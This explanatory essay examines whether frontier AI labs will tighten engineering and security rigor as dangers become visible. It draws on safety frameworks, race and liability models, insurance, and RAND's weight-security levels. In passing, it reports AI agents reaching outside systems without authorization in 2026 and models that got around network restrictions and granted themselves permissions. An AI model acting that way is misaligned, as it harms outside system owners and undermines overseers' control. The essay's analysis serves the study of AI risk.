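# Will frontier AI labs become more rigorous as the stakes become visible?

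## The expectation that labs will tighten up, and what it claims

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, and the usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In a post on the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled that these models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code, operate a computer and carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Anthropic added that each of these abilities had brought new risks, and that it expected this to continue.

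Many people who follow the labs take comfort in the prediction that, whatever their habits today, the labs will get careful once the danger is plain, because nobody wants to be responsible for a catastrophe. Others doubt it, given the labs' record so far. The two groups often misunderstand each other, partly because "careful" and "plain" can each mean several things.

Here, being careful means engineering rigor, the degree to which people specify, test and review their work, stop when a check fails, and keep known errors from coming back. Suppose programmers at an online shop change the code that issues refunds. Before the change reaches customers, it goes through automated tests, including one that checks that no refund exceeds the price paid. If that test fails, the launch stops, even if the marketing department has already announced the new version. A second programmer reviews the fix,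 and someone adds a test for that exact mistake. A less careful shop may have the same tests, but its manager decides the failure is probably nothing and launches anyway.

At a frontier lab, the same habits have to cover code, training data, tests of what a model can do, and the release gate, which is a review that a model must pass before wider use. They also have to cover the security of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. A slip is an avoidable error that gets past all this into a launch, a training run or a live system.

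### What "visible" can mean

Stakes are visible when the people making decisions can see the danger. They may see it in a capability test, where a lab finds under controlled conditions that its model can do something dangerous. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

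They may also see it in a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The 2026 incidents, in which labs' own AI agents reached outside systems without authorization, were mostly near misses, though the owners of those systems might reasonably say they were harmed. Finally, they may see it in harm on a scale that nobody disputes.

Someone can be quite sure that labs would react to a disaster without having any particular reason to think they would react to a test score. A test result comes early, but at first only the lab sees it, and people can dispute what it means. Harm is not open to dispute in the same way, but it comes late. If the first undeniable harm is also too large to recover from, a prediction about how labs behave afterwards is of very little use.

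In practice, these kinds of evidence arrive mixed together. In August 2026, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited both the incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that Astra might cross OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking ability. Both had come up within several weeks. An outsider cannot easily tell which of them led OpenAI to act, or whether the evidence about Astra would have been enough alone.

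### Three strengths of the claim

"Labs will tighten up" covers at least three claims, and evidence that settles one can leave the others open.

1. The weak claim: some practices tighten. It fails if labs that have seen a danger go on testing, securing and releasing models much as before. A rewritten policy with no change in what staff do would not rescue it. One well-documented improvement is enough to make it true, which is why it should reassure nobody very much.
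2. The broad claim: practice tightens wherever safety depends on it. One bad gap counts against this. A lab might guard its releases closely and neglect its training runs, or find an error, publish the finding, and then make the same error in a later model.
3. The timely claim: practice tightens fast enough to keep pace with the danger. It fails if safeguards regularly arrive after the model that needed them is already in use, including use inside the lab, or if the lag grows from one generation of models to the next. Getting through such a lag unharmed would not count as a success, since it could be luck.

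Most of the comfort people take from the expectation seems to depend on the timely claim, but the evidence they offer is mostly about the weak one.

### Why one might expect it

The best general argument for optimism comes from Stefan Schubert (2016), *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, which proposed that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a bad outcome. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution, forecasts that resources would run out, and the "Y2K" computer bug. He thinks most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not acted. Schubert called the error sleepwalk bias and gave two causes. First, extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interfere with it. Second, people confuse predicting a disaster with warning of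 one, so a statement meant as "this will happen unless we act" is recorded as a forecast that was too gloomy.

This argument has some force when applied to frontier labs. Forecasters who assume that a lab will keep its present habits when it has a far more dangerous model are doing exactly what Schubert describes. But his examples are hand-picked, as one commenter on the essay noticed, and showing a bias would require gathering a representative sample of such predictions and checking how they turned out, which is hard to do. Schubert himself presented the bias as only one consideration, which stronger ones might outweigh.

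Schubert also listed conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely. The catastrophe may come too fast, be hard to observe, or not be salient enough to override more immediate concerns. Conflict or free-riding may get in the way, or the problem may be technically harder than people first thought. He gave artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across nearly all intellectual work, as a possible example of a disaster that the relevant people cannot observe well. Competition between labs readily fits the condition about conflict. So the essay supports the weak claim fairly well, but the conditions it lists are also ways the timely claim could fail.

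In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that people would see new risks coming long before they arrived. He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects a series of merely grumpy and annoying machines to come before any really malevolent one. But people don't always act on the risks they see. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the American response to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Americans already knew that Soviet science was advancing but stayed complacent until the launch. They then changed course quickly, and by 1959 the annual budget of the National Science Foundation was triple its earlier level. On this account, Americans acted on what they knew only after a shock, which suggests that near misses are more likely than test results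 to make labs more rigorous.

Labs have made promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie required safeguards to stated capabilities. The level of ability that triggers stricter safeguards is called a capability threshold. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023 and built it on if-then commitments. If a model passes a given level, for instance in biology that could help someone make a weapon, then Anthropic must adopt stricter protections against misuse and theft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, recounts that the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Under the 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model past the threshold only if it had the required safeguards in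 place and had completed a further assessment.

OpenAI's policy has a similar purpose. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* is meant to give the most severe risks attention "commensurate with their magnitude". In the first version, OpenAI undertook to forecast how risks would develop so that it would have lead time for safety and security measures.

These documents put the expectation in writing and name the triggers in advance. Anthropic says its framework led it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and it switched on the stricter set of safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the framework's first version. This is decent evidence for the weak claim, though much of it comes from Anthropic itself.

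Labs have also changed their commitments. In version 3.0 of its framework, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the original form of its commitment to pause. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it publishes safety goals that it grades in public but does not treat as hard commitments. It explained that one company alone might be unable to implement some of the safeguards it had sketched for later levels. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but it already had that freedom, and the clarification did not commit it to pausing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was also redrafting its framework and had introduced new monitoring with a compute overhead of about 20%. Frameworks can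 therefore loosen or tighten as their triggers approach, and the text a lab publishes in a calm year is a weak guide to which will happen.

### Why one might doubt it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue from how other fields handle problems they take seriously. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes American air traffic, which has over 44,000 flights a day and has had about one fatal accident a year over the last two decades. Investigators write nearly two hundred pages after such an accident. One report traces an engine failure to a fatigue crack in fan blade No. 13 and gives the number of flight cycles the blade had been through.

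Yudkowsky and Soares add that NASA allows at most a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew on a launch, and the crew are volunteers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent, and Anthropic continues to build AI. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that no developer is "even mildly cautious or rigorous" in its safety plans or practices.

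The contrast is striking, but aviation is a mature industry and frontier AI is a young one. Aviation did not start out with two-hundred-page reports, and many of its rules came after crashes. The labs' current practices don't show that they will never develop the same habits. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that aviation could survive its crashes and learn from them, while superhuman AI allows only one real attempt. If they are right, the weak claim could be true without the added rigor doing any good.

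Years earlier, Yudkowsky (2017) had questioned whether the stakes would become visible. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Five of eight groups of three did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. People check whether others are worried, while those others are doing the same.

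Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it works because everyone knows that everyone has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. With AI, he expects only signs like the smoke, which people can always dispute, until very near the end. *The Lemoine Effect*, a later piece by Yudkowsky and Soares, is named after a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient. They suggest that such signs might lose their effect because the most easily alarmed person gives each warning too early. Others rightly dismiss it, and afterwards the subject is hard to bring up again.

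Anthropic's experience with its own thresholds closely matches this prediction. In 2026 the company reported that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but found that it could not make a strong case for others to act while it was uncertain about the risk.

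A lab can add a check of its own before the world agrees that one is needed, and OpenAI placed Astra above a threshold without waiting for a consensus. The fire-alarm argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt collective caution than caution within one company. Still, each lab can see several others carrying on, which may discourage it from acting alone.

The same essay makes a blunter claim, which Yudkowsky calls the law of continued failure. A country incompetent enough to protect its bank accounts with a nine-digit password stored in plain text will not respond well after a hundred million passwords leak, because a country able to respond well would not have set things up that way. Applied to labs, the law predicts that carelessness at low stakes will continue at high ones. This is a useful hypothesis because it can be checked against the record. It is surely too strong as a law,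 since organizations do sometimes reform. Yudkowsky allows for reform when a system already does most things right and fails in only a step or two, and people disagree about whether that describes any of the labs.

Even leaders who see the danger clearly and sincerely want to respond may be unable to make their lab careful on demand. Each time the lab trains a more capable model, someone has to ask whether it is safe to run, and halting indefinitely has to be a real option. Checks slow people down, and staff who do not believe in the danger will find ways around them. A halt leaves whole teams idle and worried about their jobs, which managers find so unpleasant that they put off discussing it. Researchers who disagree can leave and do the same work at a competitor.

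Habits of this sort also take years to build. Genesis Health System, a group of five hospitals in Iowa, reported a fall in its rate of serious safety events, by its own count, but the improvement came over about eight years of deliberate work on management and culture, even though hospital staff can see when a patient dies and badly want to prevent it. A lab may still be able to change, but one that starts when the danger becomes plain may finish well after it needed to, so the argument counts most against the timely claim.

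### Whether ordinary engineering would be enough

People also disagree about what tightening would achieve. Joshua Achiam was a longtime OpenAI researcher and later its chief futurist, and Calcalist listed him in August 2026 among the people who had recently left the company. He has long argued for ordinary professional practice. In 2021 he wrote that adopting the safety practices common in other engineering fields would be enough, and that people worried about extinction had made a very dumb mistake in rejecting them. In 2022 he called for a specification, hundreds of pages long, that would set out how a system should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable there.

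Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He had spent years as a physicist at a firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. He explains that such engineers know exactly what a device must do and in what conditions. They use models to predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts, and they compare those predictions with many measurements from tests, because a device could pass a test even if the engineers had overlooked some factor. Even then, nobody relies on the device until a realistic full-scale test has matched the predictions.

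Byrnes does not see how to write the specification for an AGI. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because the business did not exist yet. An AI able to found such companies would be valuable because it could work out how to run them for itself. Byrnes still considers these rigorous practices the bare minimum for getting a system to work the first time in a new situation, and he thinks existing labs lack the ability, culture and time to apply them, and in general even the desire.

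Commenters raised practical objections. One pointed out that much of the safety work on current chatbots already consists of writing a giant specification, which grows as the models improve. Another recommended methods from industrial accident prevention, which specify the outcomes to avoid and leave the rest of the behavior open. A third suggested that very high reliability on narrow tasks, say a 99.99% success rate, would be a large part of the solution. Byrnes replied to the third by comparing such a system to a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and then has to drive fast in cold rain. For him, the central question is how much the world in which an AI ends up acting will differ from the one in which people could safely test it. If the difference is small, Achiam's program would help a lot, and a lab that fulfilled the broad claim would have done most of what safety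 requires. If it is large, a lab could pass every check it knows how to write and still not know what its system will do.

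## When higher stakes give a company reason to take more care

There is an ordinary economic argument that a firm will take more care as its products get more dangerous, even if its managers are not especially good people. Accidents cost the firm money, so if the possible accident gets bigger while the price of preventing it stays the same, more prevention is worth paying for.

A small model, built for this text with invented numbers, illustrates how far this argument goes. The numbers are not estimates of what any real lab spends or risks.

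### One firm's choice

A firm chooses an amount of rigor, r. Each unit costs c in work, such as engineers' time and test runs, and d in delay, meaning the business the firm loses because rivals launch while it is still checking. Without any rigor, the probability of an accident is p0. Each unit cuts that probability by the same proportion, which makes it p0·exp(−k·r), where k measures how well the checks work. An accident costs society L, and the firm bears a share s of that loss through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own business. The firm picks r to make this total as small as possible:

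(c + d)·r + s·L·p0·exp(−k·r)

One more unit of rigor costs c + d. At the margin it saves the firm k·s·L·p, where p is the accident probability the firm has already reached. The firm keeps adding checks until the saving has shrunk to the cost, and rearranging gives:

p·L = (c + d) / (k·s)

The left side is the expected social loss, the probability of an accident times its size. L does not appear on the right, so if an accident becomes ten times as bad, the firm cuts the probability of one to a tenth and the expected loss stays the same.

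Suppose k is 1, so each unit of rigor removes about 63% of the remaining risk. Let p0 be 10%, let the firm bear 10% of the loss, and let c and d be $10 million each. If an accident would cost $10 billion, the firm buys 1.6 units and lowers the probability of an accident to 2%, for an expected loss of $200 million. If an accident would cost $100 billion, the firm buys 3.9 units and lowers the probability to 0.2%, and the expected loss is still $200 million.

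The optimists are partly right, since this firm voluntarily made an accident ten times less likely. It is still too careless, because a firm that bore the whole loss would have brought the expected loss down to $20 million. The result also depends on each unit of rigor cutting the risk by the same proportion. If the easy checks come first and later ones cut the risk by a smaller proportion, which seems likely in most engineering, the expected loss rises slowly as the stakes grow.

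The cost of delay, d, is a bigger problem because a model able to do $100 billion of damage is probably also worth a lot to whoever sells it first. If d rises to $100 million per unit, the firm buys 2.2 units, which leaves a 1.1% probability of an accident and an expected loss of $1.1 billion. An observer could accurately report that the firm had become more rigorous, since it tests more and is less likely to have an accident than before, even though the expected harm has grown more than fivefold.

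| Case | Units of rigor | Accident probability | Expected social loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn accident | 1.6 | 2% | $200M |
| $100bn accident | 3.9 | 0.2% | $200M |
| $100bn accident, delay costs $100M per unit | 2.2 | 1.1% | $1.1bn |
| $100bn accident, firm acts as if it had $1bn at stake | 1.6 | 2% | $2bn |
| $100bn accident, checks a tenth as effective | 16.1 | 2% | $2bn |
| $100bn accident, checks a tenth as effective, firm unaware | 3.9 | 6.8% | $6.8bn |

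### What breaks the link

The firm should act as if it had $10 billion at stake when its share of a $100 billion accident is 10%. It might act as if it had only $1 billion at stake because that is all it owns, because its managers think the accident is a tenth as likely as it really is, or because nearly all the harm would fall on strangers who cannot make it pay. In each case, the firm behaves as it did when the accident was ten times smaller, and the expected loss is $2 billion.

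Economists have long studied the limit on what a firm can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that leaves them owing $100,000 exactly like one that leaves them owing $30,000. He also described an electric utility with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety.

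Shavell found the problem milder under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care. Taking proper care then frees the firm from liability altogether, which is a stronger incentive than just making an accident less likely. But a court has to know what proper care is, and people still disagree about that for frontier AI. Big labs can pay for a great deal of harm, including a chatbot's libel, so the limit on what they can pay matters mainly for very large accidents. Those are the accidents people have in mind when they predict that labs will get careful.

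If each unit of rigor is only a tenth as effective as assumed and the firm in the example knows it, the firm spends about four times as much and still ends up with a 2% risk. If the firm doesn't know, it buys the usual 3.9 units and believes it has cut the risk to 0.2%, when the risk is actually 6.8%. Byrnes's worry about testing an AI in one world and using it in another concerns this second case.

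Visible harm mainly affects what a company believes about the danger and what share of the loss it bears. After a public accident, managers find it hard to keep thinking the danger is remote, and the victims know whom to blame. Investigators may also learn which check failed, which would make later checks work better. But the accident doesn't by itself reduce what the company loses by delaying a release. A worrying result in a capability test has even less effect, since at first it changes only beliefs. It may even increase the loss from delay, because many customers would pay for a model that is very good at finding security holes.

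### What rivals do to the cost of delay

In the model above, the value of d is assumed. Race models are attempts to explain where it comes from. Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the top score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team gets nothing.

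The formula gives a 50% risk of disaster with two teams and 80% with five if µ is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster, and no team knows anyone's skill, even its own. The risk is higher with more teams because a team's own carelessness hurts it only if it wins, and each team wins less often when there are more of them.

Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that information increased the risk. With two teams and µ set to 2, so that skill counts for more, their formulas give a risk of zero when nobody knows any team's skill, 33% when each team knows its own, and 42% when everyone knows every team's. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but more teams can lower it when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot.

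The teams in this model learn how strong their rivals are. They know the danger from the start, including the exact probability that their own AI will cause a disaster, and they cut corners anyway. If real labs are anything like these teams, making the stakes visible will not be enough to make them more rigorous.

Later work has weakened the finding about information. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) objected that Armstrong and his colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. In their own model of competing states, a lead only improves the odds of winning. Rivals who learn each other's strength compete less if they are far apart, but drop safety to win if they are close. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge in this model only when small leads decide the race. No one knows whether they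 do so in frontier AI.

The finding about the number of firms has held up better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry among more firms shifts more of the total toward speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, her school's news page, 2026). This would explain why some executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it. It also gives them a selfish reason to want rules that bind everyone, which may be part of why the industry called for a slowdown in 2026.

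Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that if a catastrophe ruins every racer no matter who causes it, the loss counts equally against deploying now and against waiting. A bigger catastrophe therefore deters nobody. Tan concludes that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of the final one, will not slow the race either, because the winner still takes everything. A penalty that falls only on the racer who deploys does affect that choice, so private liability can deter deployment even when the shared risk does not.

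This bleak result depends largely on the assumption that the rival will press ahead whatever happens. Tan himself cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. He says the difference is that they model the choice before the race starts, while he models a race already under way.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia, models firms that watch each other and respond. It begins with an exchange in Davos in January 2026. Someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In the model, the danger eventually grows large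 enough relative to the profits that each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each firm can see immediately when its rival stops, both stop. If the news travels too slowly, or if each firm thinks its rival may be the sort that never stops, they can end up racing until disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), contains the best theoretical support for the hopeful view. In its model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety. If the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk, they may settle into either racing or restraint, and at high risk the equilibrium in which both always race disappears. So a rise in danger can turn a race into mutual caution without government intervention. But the firms have to know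 how large the danger is, and each has to be able to see what the other has built. A firm that can hide its internal progress can gain a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to keep up.

These effects are hard to quantify, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs in the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that beats human scientists in every field. If the labs race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they take 69 months, and the chance is 4.1%. If they race but each has to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, instead of a twentieth, the chance only falls to 53.6%. More rigor therefore leaves most of the danger in place when labs still lose as much by delaying.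 A lab that slows down alone also does little to reduce the danger, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

Gan attributes most of the speed to the prize for arriving first. A lab driven only by impatience, and counting only its own share of the danger, would slow down a good deal. But he took the 18 months and the 75% from someone else's scenario, and he set the incentive to win at whatever strength would make the labs race that hard. His figures therefore show how strong the incentive would have to be, but they aren't evidence that it is that strong.

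Competition can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that firms sometimes rush to deploy for the advantage of being first and sometimes hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. For a while, a lab gains more than it loses by letting someone else release the first really dangerous agent and studying what goes wrong.

Hardly anyone has tested these ideas on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe move took a player forward one step. An unsafe move took them forward a step and a half and brought a larger immediate reward, but it raised that player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

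The researchers had predicted that people facing a 90% risk would play more safely than people facing a 60% risk, but they found no difference. This counts against the simple model, because each player bore the whole risk and knew how large it was. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move when their opponent had just made one, and those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risk. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The players also weren't running companies. Still, the experiment is one of the few pieces of evidence about how people behave in such a race, and it suggests that they respond more to what their rival does than to the size of the risk.

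### Whether customers, staff and insurers make safety pay

A company also has other reasons to be careful. Customers avoid products that hurt them, good engineers don't want to work for a reckless company, and insurers charge more for bad risks. These pressures would all raise the share of the loss that a lab bears, and they could do so before any disaster.

Higher stakes surely give a company reason to prevent everyday failures. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files wants an agent that won't delete them, and a lab that can't offer one will lose the sale. The same reasoning doesn't apply to harm to outsiders, because the customer does not suffer it. The think tank CNAS (2026) expects that users may demand either more safety and security or less, depending on how AI companies choose to make money.

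National Law Review's *Rogue AI* cites a Pew survey in which 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, but people keep buying from many companies they say they distrust. Investors reportedly ordered six times as many Anthropic shares as were on offer, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, after the company had told them that models had got around network restrictions and given themselves permissions nobody had granted. Investors may have allowed for that in the price, but it did not put them off.

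The evidence on staff is thinner. Tan mentions the safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI and other labs in 2024 and said that commercial deadlines were coming before safety. Losing them must have hurt the labs in some way, but it also removed some of the people most likely to object the next time a deadline came before safety.

Insurance looks more promising, because an insurer has its own money at stake and so has a reason to look closely. According to Shavell, insurance gives a firm good reason to take care if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and sets the premium to match. If the insurer can't see this, being insured makes the firm less careful, since someone else will pay. His example is an insurer that cannot tell how well a utility trains the people who run its nuclear plant. Much of a lab's rigor is similarly hard to observe. An underwriter can more easily confirm that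 a test suite exists than that engineers stop when it fails.

At the moment, little insurance is available to encourage such care. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. One source said the real figure was much lower, and all agreed that it fell far short of the possible claims. *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports specialist insurers' view that the biggest AI companies might face liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models stops at $50 million. The head of one AI insurer said that the labs would happily buy billions in cover, but that it doesn't exist.

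Insurers could face many AI claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not a thousand or ten thousand linked claims from one provider's mistake. Many insurers have responded by moving to exclude AI risks. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes standard wording, in effect since January 2026, that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and Bloomberg Law counts 2,369 such exclusions filed across 49 states by the middle of the year. These mostly affect businesses that use AI. A business that has to pay for an AI's mistakes itself may well ask harder questions of the lab that made it, so the exclusions could make labs a little more careful.

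OpenAI has also considered insuring itself through a company it owns. That would leave the losses with the lab, as an economist would want, but it might mean that no outside underwriter reviews the lab's work. Some people in the industry have asked for a government backstop, which would reduce the labs' share of the losses from a disaster unless it came with conditions.

Underwriters who do sell AI policies often run simulations to see how frequently a model makes mistakes, which the Hindustan Times article calls a de facto audit. This is a real check, and labs have a commercial reason to pass it. However, some of the policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer can't explain. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and into another company's servers could easily fall outside both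 kinds of policy.

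## Protection of model weights as capabilities grow

A lab has a stronger commercial reason to guard its model weights than to prevent most other harm to outsiders, because a thief would be taking the lab's own property. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research nonprofit RAND, puts the cost of training at a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per roughly 750 words. Someone who copied the weights would avoid the training cost and pay only to run the model.

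Others would bear part of the loss, though. A thief can remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and the lab cannot see how the thief then uses the model. Copying leaves the original file in place, so the lab may not notice the theft, and every further copy works as well as the first. A lab can ban a customer or fix a faulty filter on a model it runs itself, but it cannot take back or control a copy on someone else's computers. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

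When a model reaches a capability threshold, the lab's safety framework requires the lab to protect the weights against more capable thieves. The weights exist as soon as training ends, so protection that starts at release leaves them exposed until then. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes OpenAI's framework as requiring security controls while a model at its "High" threshold is still in development. Tightening many other safeguards after an accident can still prevent the next one, but securing weights after a theft protects only later models, so it matters whether labs tighten security before a theft happens.

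### Five levels of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed more than thirty experts, including security staff at frontier labs and people from national security agencies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They also set out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the kind of attacker it should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Examples |
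|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Skilled individuals, or capable groups that are not trying very hard |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
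| SL5 | The most capable institutions, in their top-priority operations | The handful of targets that a leading state cares about most |

The requirements rise steeply from one level to the next. SL2 consists mainly of ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. A lab needs two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4, and eight at SL5. SL5 also requires keeping the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users. In mid-2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Its experts largely agreed about the bottom two levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state.

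In May 2025, when labs had not said publicly which security level they had reached, Lisa Thiergart gave an estimate in *Security* (Thiergart, 2025). She co-leads a cross-industry group that wants American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years. She thought most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with the most advanced perhaps doing some of SL4 and a few labs far behind. This is one well-placed person's impression, and it is now more than a year old. She also mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. RAND's SL2 benchmark allows weights only on servers, so any lab where this happened had not finished SL2.

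### What Anthropic switched on in May 2025

Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The numbers do not correspond to RAND's. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the third level is required when a model can significantly help people with a basic science background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not meet this threshold, but it had improved enough on related tasks that Anthropic began preparing the stricter safeguards early. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of those tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it launched the model with them.

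This is good evidence for the weak claim. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls in response to test results it considered inconclusive, even though nobody had, as far as anyone knows, stolen a Claude model or used one to make a weapon.

Many of the controls restrict access. To use the weights, an employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which expires after a limited time. Company laptops run only approved software. Sensitive code needs extra reviews, though Claude helps with the routine ones. Other controls are meant to detect intruders and include central logs, automatic alerts and decoy systems. At the time, 5.2% of employees worked on security or closely related work, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% range that the standard anticipated. Anthropic acknowledged that many of these measures were best practice at other security-conscious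 companies.

Anthropic considered one control more unusual, a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The limit helps the defender because a frontier model's weights can take up a terabyte or more. To illustrate with numbers that aren't Anthropic's, copying a terabyte would take about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second, but less than three hours at 100 megabytes per second. The lower limit would give the security team more than a week to notice a constant full-speed transfer and cut it off.

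A lab also has to send data out to its customers. A thousand people who each receive 50 words per second need only about 0.3 megabytes per second in total, but a million people need 300 megabytes per second, and a limit that high would let a terabyte out in under an hour. A busy lab therefore has to limit the outgoing data from each group of machines separately, and an intruder who controls several groups can take a different piece of the weights from each. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. RAND itself put hardware-enforced limits at SL4.

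In May 2025 Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary and expected them to eventually become low enough that an attacker would find it very hard to get the weights out undetected. The plan was reasonable, but the limits could not yet be relied on to do what the example describes. The extra days also help only if someone is watching for intrusions, and RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

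### Whom the standard leaves out

Under ASL-3, Anthropic has to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers are hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic excluded states that target it specifically, along with about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws, because the model should not add much to what such groups can already do. This reasoning makes sense for biological weapons, where a state program has its own experts, but less so for a model that could speed up AI research, which a state might want very much.

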